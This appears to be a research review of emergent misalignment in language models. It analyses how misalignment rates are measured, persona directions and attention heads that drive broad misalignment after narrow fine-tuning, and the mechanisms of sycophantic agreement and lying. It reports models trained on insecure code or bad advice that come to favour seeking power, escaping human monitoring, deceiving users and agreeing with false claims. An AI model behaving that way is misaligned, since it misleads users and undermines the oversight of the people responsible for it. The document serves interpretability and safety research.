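Researchers usually summarize emergent misalignment as the share of answers a judge rates as misaligned. Betley and colleagues reported 20 percent on a set of eight questions and 6 percent on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, suspect that the gap comes from how the questions were selected. Betley's team registered the 48 questions in advance, but chose the eight afterwards because the answers were interesting. The larger set covers creative writing, vulnerable users, problems with humans and medical advice, according to *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026).

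If $p_i$ is the share of misaligned answers to question $i$, the rate is

$$R=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i$$

This is the formative equation with equal weights and no error term. Pooling the two sets gives (8 × 20 + 48 × 6)/56, or 8 percent. The same model is therefore 20, 6 or 8 percent misaligned, depending on which questions make up the index.

The gap alone doesn't prove that the rate is merely an index, because a hard exam produces lower marks than an easy one even if both measure the same ability. Apart from chance, though, two such exams should rank students in the same order, and students with equal marks should have similar strengths.

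Domingues and colleagues provide data for such a check. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight behaviors, including deception, discrimination, flattery, invented facts and hostility to humans. They excluded test questions that came from the same domain as the training data. For each behavior, they calculated how much of the possible increase had occurred, where 0 means no change and 1 means every answer showed the behavior. The average was 0.23, compared with −0.02 for control models, nearly all of which were trained on the same prompts with good answers.

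Across the fine-tuned models, the rate on Betley's eight questions correlates at 0.84 with the average change in the eight behaviors, but it is a much weaker guide to which behaviors changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68 percent differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Training on insecure code gave an average rate of zero in these open models but still raised discrimination by 0.18. Training on wrong mathematics also gave a rate of zero but raised deception by 0.31.

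In the same experiment, a single component explained 77.5 percent of the variance in the eight behaviors, and all eight had positive loadings on it, which could support a common cause. But Domingues and colleagues had subtracted each dataset's average before extracting the component, so most of the remaining variance came from differences between the eight base models. The average change ranged from 0.001 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 in Ministral-3-14B. The researchers suggest that their training method left most of one internal pathway in Qwen3.8-27B untouched. The large component may therefore reflect how strongly the training affected each model, which would make all eight behaviors correlate even if each had its own mechanism.

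The hostility tests include questions close to the agent's behaviors. Answers in favor of acquiring power and answers in favor of escaping human monitoring each rose by 0.22. A shared source would produce similar increases, but these figures are averages over all the fine-tuned models, so they don't show whether the same models changed on both.

The index also depends on which answers a study counts. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* discards answers with a coherence score below 30, while Domingues and colleagues require a score above 50. One of the eight questions asks how to make money quickly. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that a bad answer to this question is unsurprising from a model trained on risky financial advice, so that study counts only answers outside the training domain.

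All of this concerns the score. A single internal source could still produce the answers that the score adds up.

### Which questions go wrong

Scores on the eight questions also change by very different amounts. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the GPT-4o experiment, and *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a Qwen model also trained on insecure code. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each question's average score fell after this training.

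| Question | GPT-4o (Schreiber and Goldstein) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What is your wish? | 32 | 22 |
| If you ruled the world | 30 | 6 |
| Three thoughts about humans and AI | 13 | 2 |
| Views on gender roles | 10 | 1 |
| How to make a quick buck | 9 | 17 |
| Guests for a dinner party | 4 | 1 |
| "I feel bored" | 3 | 17 |
| "I've had enough of my husband" | 2 | 5 |

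If the questions measured one trait in the same way in both models, those with large changes in one model should also show large changes in the other. The rank correlation between the columns is only 0.29, which is indistinguishable from zero with eight questions. This resembles the failures of measurement invariance in personality tests. The comparison is rough because the GPT-4o figures are differences in alignment from a model trained on secure code, while the Qwen figures are differences in harmlessness from the original model.

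Even the format of a question affects how harmless the answers are. After training, the Qwen model's harmlessness score on the question about quick money was 80 in ordinary prose, 97 when the answer had to be in JSON, a format for structured data, and 74 when the prompt supplied a template that looked like code. Betley and colleagues had trained their model on code, so a code-like template may make the question more like the training examples.

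In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether harmful behavior spreads more to prompts that are closer to the training data. They took 822 prompts from real conversations and used the original model's activations to measure each prompt's distance from the training data. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the trained models gave less harmful answers to more distant prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73. This figure probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer with the strongest correlation. When they rewrote datasets in a different format but kept the content, for example by turning medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average.

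If a single source with fixed loadings were responsible, the same questions would go wrong whatever the training data. The effect of similarity to the training data fits Thomson's account better, because prompts that resemble that data should use more of the components that training changed. A mixed account, in which a shared source is easier to activate in familiar contexts, also fits.

### How robust is the effect?

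Training on insecure code does not misalign every model. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it and tested them with 240 unfinished sentences about subjects such as deception, power and self-preservation. They repeated the training with a second random seed for all but one model. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, were significantly more misaligned in both runs than copies trained on secure code. Training on reckless medical advice, which is closer in subject to the test, misaligned all 12. When they trained GPT-4o on insecure code, it gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions 7.5 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent in the original study.

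Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, call emergent misalignment brittle. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and reproduced the misalignment. About 40 examples of good advice then seemed to cure it, and the model stayed aligned even after more training on bad advice. This resembled the last prediction in the table, that a strongly linked network may stay inactive after all its behaviors are blocked. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, training on bad advice misaligned the model again. Response length therefore explains the apparent cure but not the original misalignment. The study used one model and the usual eight questions, so it is better evidence against claims of rapid recovery than against emergent misalignment itself.

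The harmful behaviors also don't always change together. Schreiber and Goldstein's misaligned GPT-4o did 23 points worse on a test of deception but still refused 98 percent of harmful requests, almost as many as before. Among the open models trained on insecure code, 15 runs led to misaligned answers or more false answers to factual questions, but only five of those runs led to both. A strong common cause should have produced more overlap, although a weak effect can miss the threshold for statistical significance by chance.

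In three of those five runs, misalignment appeared at an earlier checkpoint than the loss of truthfulness. In one run it appeared later, and in the other both appeared at the same checkpoint. These runs cannot test the prediction about order of onset, because they vary the model and the random seed but not the training data. A proper test would train one copy of a model on insecure code and another on bad medical advice, then compare the order in which the other behaviors appear.

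## Does broad misalignment after narrow training have one internal source?

Much of the broad misalignment that follows narrow training depends on a small part of a model's activations. When researchers keep a model from using that part during training, the misalignment mostly does not appear, and when they add it to an ordinary model, the model gives harmful answers. But removing it from an already misaligned model leaves some of the misalignment in place, and researchers often find different candidates for the source in models trained on different data. The experiments support a shared cause, though it is probably not the only one.

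### How to test for an internal source

To test whether several behaviors have one source, researchers start with a candidate, such as a direction along which a model's activations differ between harmful and ordinary answers. They check whether removing it weakens all the behaviors and whether adding it to an unaffected model produces them all. Almost any disturbance changes a network's output somewhat, so they repeat both tests with random directions for comparison.

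A candidate source that passes could still belong to a network in which the behaviors also affect one another. The remaining test is to hold the candidate at its normal level, force one behavior and watch the others. For example, a researcher could write a harmful answer into the model's side of a conversation. If the model's next answers on other subjects also became harmful, the behaviors would be affecting one another by a route that bypasses the candidate.

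Researchers have found, removed and added candidates, usually with random controls. None of the studies in this section took the remaining step.

Removing a candidate source throughout training shows whether the model needs it to learn the behavior, while removing it after training shows whether the behavior still depends on it.

### A persona subspace in the original model

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, identified a candidate internal source before any misaligned training. The order matters because a direction taken from a misaligned model may be a product of that training rather than something the training used.

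Nadaf worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a post-trained open model. The model first answered 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) under a neutral prompt. It then processed each finished answer twice, once after a prompt that described the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the writer as careful. The words of the answer were identical both times, so any difference in the activations over those words came from the prompts. For one answer at one layer, the difference is

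$$\delta = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}$$

where $\bar h^{+}$ and $\bar h^{-}$ are the average activations after the reckless and the careful prompt. Each is a list of 5,120 numbers. For each domain, Nadaf collected the differences from 24 layers and kept the four directions that best summarized them. Four directions together span a subspace, a small region of all the states the activations could take. The overlap of two such subspaces is

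$$\Omega = \tfrac{1}{4}\lVert U_a^{\top}U_b\rVert^2$$

where $U_a$ and $U_b$ hold the four directions for each domain. It is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. Random subspaces would overlap by 4/5120, or about 0.0008, while the four domains overlapped by 0.51 on average. The model evidently represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in similar ways.

The shared persona subspace overlapped with the shared style subspace by only 0.18, which suggests that it represents more than a style of writing. Nadaf built the style subspaces from contrasts such as formal and casual, and they overlapped across domains even more than the persona subspaces did, by 0.80. That is unsurprising, because a formal tone is much the same in medicine and in code, so the comparison between persona and style is more informative.

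Nadaf also looked for a link to broad misalignment in the first training step. In 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts, a first step on insecure code favored misaligned answers to unrelated questions more than a first step on the same code with an educational purpose. This is weak support for a link that existed before training. The difference was only about 7 percent as large as the effect the two steps shared, and a first step on harmless chat favored misaligned answers more than either. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version.

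### Removing and adding the subspace

For the interventions, Nadaf used up to four persona directions at each of three middle layers. If $Q$ holds the directions at one layer, the projection replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h - QQ^{\top}h$$

which sets the part of $h$ inside the subspace to zero. Nadaf applied this at every step of fine-tuning on risky financial advice and switched it off before testing. Without the projection, 27.7 percent of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. With it, none were. Projecting out a random subspace with the same number of directions left the rate at 27.5 percent.

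The ordinary fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers in 58 of 83 groups of questions, and the projected model gave them in none. The subspace overlaps with the direction for the model's usual assistant character, but removing only the part of the subspace outside that direction also reduced misalignment to zero.

To test the reverse, Nadaf took the original model, with no fine-tuning, and added the leading persona direction $\hat u$ to its activations:

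$$h + \alpha s\hat u$$

Here $s$ is the typical length of the activations at that layer and $\alpha$ is the dose. No answers were misaligned at a dose of 0.1, but 5.6 percent were at 0.2 and 45.4 percent at 0.3, well above the fine-tuned model's rate. A random direction had no effect at these doses. At 0.5, the persona direction made nearly all answers incoherent.

These results are weaker evidence for a common cause than they seem, because the random control for the projection is weak. A random set of four directions accounts for only about 0.08 percent of the activations' squared length, and the persona subspace accounts for much more. The comparison therefore cannot show whether this subspace matters more than any other subspace that the model uses heavily. Nadaf acknowledges that the study lacks a control matched for use. The style subspace might have served as one.

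A more serious problem is that the projection also eliminated the behavior in the training data. It reduced the rate of bad financial advice from 90 percent to zero, although Nadaf had set a maximum drop of five percentage points in advance. If the persona is a shared source and the projection holds it fixed, training can still change whatever affects only financial advice. The model should then learn to give bad financial advice without learning other misconduct, but it learned neither. Every account predicts no spillover when the trained behavior does not change. On a network account, for instance, bad financial advice cannot lead to other misconduct if the model never gives it.

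The result is harder to interpret because the same scale determines whether financial advice is bad and whether other answers are misaligned. Any intervention that makes all answers more acceptable therefore moves both rates toward zero. Nadaf concludes that the projection may have removed either a misaligned persona or the model's ability to represent a bad character at all.

In a similar experiment, Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while projecting out a single persona direction extracted from models that were already misaligned. Broad misalignment fell from 4.75 to 1.6 percent, compared with 4.4 percent when they projected out a random direction. The trained behavior mostly survived, with the model writing insecure code 8.0 percent of the time, against 10.4 percent for the random control.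 They scored the code for security and the other answers for harmfulness, so one result did not determine the other.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to training one behavior while holding its suspected source fixed. Relative to the random control, spillover fell by almost two thirds and the trained behavior by about a quarter, which is roughly what we would expect if the behaviors share a source. The remaining spillover could mean that the direction captured only part of the source or that the behaviors are also connected in other ways. Each condition had only one training run, but Casademunt and others had already used a similar method in 2025 to reduce misalignment from insecure code about tenfold.

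### Blocking and editing the weights

Nadaf filtered the persona subspace out of the weight gradient, so that training could not change the weights along it, and left the activations alone. This had almost no effect on misalignment, which was 26.6 percent with the filter and 26.7 percent without it, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. When the filter instead kept only the weight changes along the subspace, misalignment reached 11.5 percent.

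A likely explanation is that training can strengthen the persona indirectly. A weight change in one layer may point outside the persona subspace, and later layers may then convert it into persona activity. The subspace would then affect what the model writes even though training stored the change elsewhere. The comparison with the activation experiment is imperfect because the weight experiment trained fewer kinds of weights.

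Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the weights after training. The first subtracted the persona part of the weight changes, which was only 0.3 percent of them, and did not reduce misalignment. The second tried to remove the standing tendency to misbehave while preserving the ability to portray a bad character, but it damaged that ability more than the tendency. The third removed the persona subspace from the output of the weights that write into the activations. However, about 97 percent of the persona subspace extracted from the edited model lay in the region that the edit should have cleared, and the model began to favor misaligned answers at the same injected dose as before.

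The structure that Nadaf describes as having re-formed may never have been lost. The dose test involved no further training, so the remaining weights may have produced the subspace all along. The three edits also relied on the same rough translation from activations to weights, and the directions it gave matched the misalignment direction hardly better than chance. The failures show that these edits did not remove what they were meant to remove, but they are not evidence that the network repairs a trait after losing it. Such evidence would matter for whether some mechanism keeps the trait's parts together.

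### Features that control misalignment

Other researchers have looked for a source by comparing models before and after misaligned training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. From 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then steered the model along each feature's direction. Ten of these features had the strongest control over misalignment.

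One of the ten, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned reasoning models. But the other nine features also induced misalignment when added and suppressed it when subtracted, so the ten could all reflect one structure or be partly separate causes.

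The feature has also not been shown to produce a drive for power. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. A wish for more power did not count unless it was malicious or illegal.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar variety in four open models. Misaligned training strengthened features for sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the characters that users invoke to get around a model's restrictions. It weakened features for safety and for the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in aligned models and returned misalignment in misaligned models to near its original rate. If several features can each do this, showing that one of them controls misalignment does not show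 that it is the only source.

### Do differently trained models share a direction?

Soligo, Turner and others argued in 2025 that misaligned models converge on the same direction. They calculated this direction by taking a misaligned model's average activations over its harmful answers and subtracting the average over its acceptable ones. Li and colleagues report that in that study, directions from models with different training data mostly had cosines above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. According to Nadaf, one model's direction also removed 90 and 78 percent of the misalignment in models trained on other data.

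Nadaf found similar agreement among three published models trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Training had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights.

The agreement is much weaker when the datasets differ in format. In an Olmo model, Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. Format alone had a large effect in a Qwen model, where the direction for bad medical advice had a cosine of only 0.46 with the direction for the same advice rewritten as code.

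They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction lowered misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3 percent. If both directions measured the same source, both removals should have reduced misalignment.

Drake and Eberstadt argue that ordinary cosines overstate how similar the directions are, even among advice datasets. Activations vary far more along some directions than others, which can make unrelated directions look alike. After correcting for this, the cosine between the financial and sports directions fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The highest corrected cosine between any two datasets was 0.27, for code and medical advice, so only about 7 percent (0.27²) of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Repeating the training on the same insecure code gave cosines of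 0.75 to 0.84, so measurement noise does not explain the low values.

In a related effect called *context confusion*, training on aligned data leads to misalignment. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that the directions for different datasets were nearly at right angles to each other in this setting, and concludes that the models had not learned a single "evilness" vector.

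Different directions may still share a source, because their effects may converge in later layers. In an example Nadaf recounts from the 2025 study by Soligo and others, a very small weight update caused broad misalignment although its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the misalignment direction. By layer 40, the cosine similarity between the update's effects and the misalignment direction had reached 0.42. A researcher who searched only one layer could therefore mistake two routes to the same mechanism for two sources.

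### Shared attention heads and partial removal

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They examined attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones. For each copy, they transplanted one head's output at a time into the original model and measured how far this moved the original model's activations toward the copy's misalignment direction.

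Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three copies. If each copy's five heads were picked independently at random from the 368 available, all three copies would have about 0.001 heads in common on average. But any fine-tuning of the same model might rely on the same heads, so the heads from a copy trained on good advice would be a better comparison.

The shared heads also had similar effects in different copies. When Haseeb and Tahir replaced the heads' outputs in one copy with those from another, the replacements had 59 to 119 percent of the effect that the copy's own outputs had on its preference for misaligned answers. Finally, they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those from the original model. The table compares the results with those of removing a subspace or direction from models that were already misaligned.

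| What researchers removed | Misaligned before (%) | After (%) | Random control (%) | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, financial advice (Nadaf) | 27.9 | 17.7 | 28.2 | 36 |
| Persona direction, medical advice (Drake and Eberstadt) | 21.4 | 9.8 | about 22 | 54 |
| Five heads, medical advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 38.9 | 22.9 | 33.5 | 41 |
| Five heads, financial advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 50.7 | 12.5 | 55.3 | 75 |
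| Five heads, sports advice (Haseeb and Tahir) | 41.7 | 11.1 | 42.6 | 73 |

All five removals reduced misalignment more than random ones did, but all five left a substantial amount. Random replacement of heads in the medical copy also reduced misalignment, so the specific effect there is smaller than 41 percent. The rates for heads come from only nine prompts, though with 16 answers to each.

The remaining misalignment may come from other sources, or the interventions may have been too weak. Drake and Eberstadt found some evidence for the second explanation. When they removed the direction at every layer instead of a few, misalignment fell to 3.1 percent, but the answers also became less coherent. Removing another dataset's direction from the same model did not stop the misalignment.

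Nadaf's two projections differ most in their results. Projection during training eliminated misalignment, but projection afterwards removed only about a third of it. One explanation is that the model needs the persona to learn misaligned behavior but then produces much of that behavior without it. This would resemble depression that continues after its original cause has gone. But projection during training also prevented the model from learning to give bad financial advice, so the misalignment may have depended less on the persona than this result suggests.

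### When steering away from the persona backfires

Pushing a model away from the persona during training can make it more misaligned. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while subtracting a multiple of the persona direction from its activations. Misalignment rose from 24.2 percent to 49.7 percent on average over three training runs. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave misalignment of 15.5 to 19.4 percent.

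Projection sets the persona's level to zero, while this kind of steering pushes it by a fixed amount and can make it strongly negative. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that gradient descent compensates by strengthening the persona more than it otherwise would. Given the random controls, the persona is probably involved in learning from bad medical advice. But steering toward the persona while training on insecure code did not cause broad misalignment, so activity along this direction is not enough on its own to cause it.

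A later study by Soligo and others (2026) offers a reason why gradient descent would use a broad persona. As Drake and Eberstadt summarize it, becoming broadly misaligned lowers training error more than learning misconduct on one subject, and the result is more stable. Drake and Eberstadt's own measurements partly support this. Shifting a model toward the persona reduced its error on insecure code (slope −0.52), while shifting it in a random direction had almost no effect. But the shift toward the persona also reduced error on secure code (slope −0.37), so most of the benefit did not depend on the code being insecure.

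The advantage of the broad solution also depends on the training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, restricts weight changes to a few directions, and the number of directions is its rank. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the 32-billion-weight model on insecure code, misalignment fell from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64. Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight freely, gave about 0.3 percent and moved the activations away from the persona. A less restricted method can build a separate mechanism for insecure code, while a severely restricted one may have to use the existing persona. The severely restricted case corresponds to a shared source that learns quickly compared with the separate parts in the earlier calculation of spillover.

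Bad medical advice does not fit this pattern, because even full fine-tuning on it caused about 22 percent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt therefore propose two routes to broad misalignment. The model can use the persona as a shortcut when it has little capacity to learn a task separately, or it can become misaligned directly when the task is already close to broad misalignment. Their measure of closeness barely distinguished medical advice from code, so the second route is still largely a hypothesis.

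Blocking particular features may also lead training to use others. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalized changes in a set of misalignment features at layer 20. This suppressed misalignment during one pass through the data, but misalignment returned with longer training, even when they froze all later layers. This suggests that other directions in layer 20 could replace the blocked features. Nadaf's projection, however, kept misalignment at 0.02 percent during a second pass, though the model still had not learned the behavior in its training data.

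### Bottleneck, summary or one cause among several

A direction can pass the removal and addition tests and still be a bottleneck, a part of the network through which several sources act. Bad training examples, hostile instructions and a rude conversation might affect different mechanisms that all make the model write like a reckless person. Removing the direction for this persona would block the effects of all three, and adding it would reproduce them. The persona would then be a common cause of the answers, but repairing one mechanism behind it would leave the others intact.

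A direction can also pass both tests if it merely summarizes separate mechanisms. Suppose that four harmful behaviors have four independent directions, $u_1$ to $u_4$, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. If harmful answers usually show all four behaviors equally, the average difference between harmful and acceptable answers points along

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}(u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4)$$

Adding $d$ strengthens all four behaviors. When all four are equally active, the activations lie exactly along $d$, so removing $d$ eliminates them all. This looks just like the result for a single source. The difference appears when only one behavior is active. Projecting $d$ out of $u_1$ leaves

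$$u_1-\tfrac{1}{2}d = \tfrac{3}{4}u_1-\tfrac{1}{4}(u_2+u_3+u_4)$$

so the behavior keeps three quarters of its strength. If $d$ were its only source, the behavior would disappear.

This possibility applies even more to a subspace, because Nadaf's projection removed up to four directions per layer and could have removed four separate mechanisms. The injection experiment is better evidence for one source because it used only the leading direction, but that direction could also be a sum of separate ones. To find out, researchers would have to score each behavior separately in cases where some of the behaviors appear without the others. Nadaf, Drake and Eberstadt, and Haseeb and Tahir all report broad misalignment as a single rate, which is an index and may hide such differences.

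A direction may also control misalignment without having caused it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent. Steering the trained model along an honesty direction taken from the original, aligned model then lowered the rate. Loss of honesty may be part of the misalignment, but this result does not show that it is the source.

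If a direction is the main source of the misalignment, activity along it should at least predict how harmful an answer will be. Li and colleagues tested this by rewording questions or appending random text fragments, which largely preserved the meaning but often greatly changed how harmful the answers were. In six tests, the correlation between activity along the misalignment direction and harmfulness ranged from −0.06 to 0.69. A direction fitted to predict harmfulness did better, with correlations from 0.33 to 0.75, but this does not show that it causes harmful answers.

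They also doubt that misaligned models have simply adopted an evil persona. Fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, but when the researchers told four original models to be evil, closeness to the training data had no consistent relationship with harmfulness. This is good evidence against a persona that is equally active on every subject, but a persona could become more active in familiar contexts.

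In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente suggest a different kind of common cause, in which narrow training damages a model's ability to simulate different characters and keep them consistent. The misaligned behaviors would all result from this damage, even if no evil persona grew stronger. Researchers looking only for a direction that becomes more active could miss it.

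Even a real common source may control different behaviors in different models. The forum post *engineering the generalisation landscape of llms* describes linking unrelated traits by freezing a small set of added weights that produces one trait, then training the rest of the model with those weights in place. This method attached a love of owls to a misaligned persona, and the link persisted when other harmful datasets brought out the misalignment. The same method also weakened the link between narrow and broad misconduct.

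## Can one trait name cover several separate mechanisms?

One trait name can cover behaviors that researchers can change separately. The best-studied example is sycophancy, or pleasing the user at the cost of accuracy. Researchers use the word for very different behaviors. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in a personal conflict, supporting their political views and failing to question how they framed a problem. Experiments suggest that a model's praise and its agreement have largely separate controls, while several forms of agreement share components.

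### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, compared three behaviors. In sycophantic agreement, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 = 5, although it knows the right answer. In genuine agreement, the model repeats a true claim. In sycophantic praise, the model tells users they are brilliant, whether or not they are right. The researchers wrote examples about arithmetic and simple facts, independently varying whether the claim was true and whether the response included praise. They then calculated a direction for each behavior.

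In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost the same in the early layers (cosine 0.99) but nearly at right angles by layer 25 (0.07). The praise direction was nearly at right angles to both in every layer (cosine below 0.2). The researchers then steered three models along each direction. The table shows how many percentage points the steered behavior changed, averaged over layers, with the largest change in either of the other two behaviors in parentheses.

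| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.63 (1.02) | 8.67 (0.40) | 9.34 (0.42) |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.40 (1.51) | 4.13 (0.24) | 3.86 (0.00) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.09 (0.55) | 7.55 (2.20) | 38.75 (7.89) |

The table is weaker evidence than it looks that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Before steering, the model accepted practically every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered it toward more sycophantic agreement and less genuine agreement. A single mechanism for agreeing with the user would give the same results. Strengthening it would make the model accept more false claims but hardly any more true ones, since the model already accepted nearly all of those. Weakening it would mainly reduce agreement with true claims, because there was almost no agreement with false ones to reduce.

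The angle between the directions has a similar explanation. Suppose the model represents whether an answer agrees with the user along a direction $a$, and whether the user's claim is true along a direction $t$ at right angles to it. In a balanced set of examples, the direction for genuine agreement is then proportional to $a+t$ and the direction for sycophantic agreement to $a-t$. Their cosine is

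$$\frac{|a|^2-|t|^2}{|a|^2+|t|^2}$$

This is close to 1 in early layers, before the model has computed whether the claim is true, and falls to zero once the two signals are equally strong. One agreement signal and one truth signal could therefore produce the change from 0.99 to 0.07 without two separate mechanisms for agreeing.

The behaviors separate less clearly on harder tests. On questions that invite common misconceptions, where Qwen3-30B already agreed with misinformation in 49.8 percent of its answers, steering sycophantic agreement changed it 4.5 times as much as any other behavior, while steering genuine agreement changed it only 2.9 times as much as any other. In conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, the model changed its position an average of 0.14 more times when steered toward sycophantic agreement and 0.10 more times when steered along the genuine-agreement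 direction.

The evidence that praise is separate from agreement is more convincing, because both had room to rise. In Qwen3-30B, steering praise changed the other behaviors at most 4 or 5 percent as much as it changed praise. In Llama-3.1-8B, the figure was about 20 percent. A small change in percentage points can hide an effect on a rare behavior, since a push that raises a rate from 50 to 62 percent would raise a rate of 1 percent only to 1.6 percent. But when Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the praise directions, the remaining activations still distinguished both kinds of agreement just as well as before.

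### Why separable states need not have separate causes

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by motive. They tested Gemma-2-9B on 948 situations involving social pressure, each with a neutral system prompt and with three others describing a persona who agrees out of warmth, one who seeks approval and one who avoids conflict. A language model that read only the responses identified the condition 57.8 percent of the time. It recognized approval-seeking in 72 percent of cases but conflict avoidance in only 18.7 percent. In Gemma's activations, however, the three modes were perfectly linearly separable from layer 14 onward, meaning that flat boundaries divided them without error.

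The model had read a different instruction in each condition, so some trace of the instruction was almost bound to remain at layer 14, the earliest layer that Jain and colleagues examined. A model that reads the same question in English and in French will also have separable activations, even if it looks up the answer in the same way. The researchers therefore repeated the test without personas, using situations that invited one mode or another, and still separated the modes with 96.7 percent accuracy at layer 18. This rules out the persona prompt as the only explanation, but the situations also differed, so the classifier could have relied on the kind of pressure the user applied.

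A linear classifier can also separate categories perfectly just because there are far more activation values than examples. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) point out in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* that this is always possible with ten examples per category and 3,584 activation values per example. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on new examples. But even a classifier that works on new examples shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

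Jain and colleagues' own interventions suggest that the three modes have much in common. The modes shared a dominant direction and differed mainly in weaker ones. Removing a mode's main directions changed the model's next-word predictions less than 7 percent as much as erasing the whole layer did. Most of the attention heads involved were also shared, although the researchers summarize the modes as relying on distinct attention circuitry. Of the 96 heads they tested, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, and none mattered specifically for either of the other two. Some of the sharing may come from the design, because all three personas included a trait called flexibility and the researchers measured each mode as a departure from the same neutral prompt.

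### Agreeing and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, looked for attention heads involved in both sycophantic agreement and lying. The sycophancy prompts contrasted users' correct and incorrect opinions, and the lying prompts contrasted true and false statements on other subjects. In twelve open models, 40 to 87 percent of the most important heads were the same for both behaviors (median 67 percent). In Gemma-2-2B, the connections between heads also had nearly the same effects in sycophancy, factual falsehood and lying on instruction (correlations above 0.97).

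When Pandey silenced the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B, sycophancy rose from 28 to 81 percent, while accuracy at judging statements hardly changed (69 to 70 percent). This casts doubt on the heads as a common cause, because silencing a source of sycophancy should reduce it. The heads apparently help the model resist false claims. Pandey suggests that they register that a statement is wrong and other components produce the agreement anyway. That would also explain a comparison between two versions of Llama with 70 billion weights. Further post-training cut sycophancy from 39 to 3.5 percent but left most of the overlap between tasks in place, with 51 of the top 72 heads shared instead of 57.

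Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, also conclude that Pandey's heads probably reflect truth and not the user's opinion. To locate the opinion inside the model, they copied activations from a conversation without an opinion into one where the user had named a wrong answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the opinion began to affect the final position in the prompt around layer 12, several layers before the model retrieved an answer. A small set of early heads transmitted this effect. Disabling them removed most of the sycophantic agreement and reduced accuracy on ordinary questions only slightly.

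These opinion heads are the best candidate so far for a common cause within sycophancy. Eight of the top ten were the same when the questions had no answer letters, when the user objected in a second turn, and when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. But when the user asked "Are you sure?", only four of the ten were the same, and the effects of individual heads correlated at 0.27. Two random sets of ten from the 544 early heads would share about 0.2 heads on average, so the mechanisms behind the two kinds of agreement overlap but are far from identical. Several heads specific to the "Are you sure?" case seemed to suppress the model's original answer.

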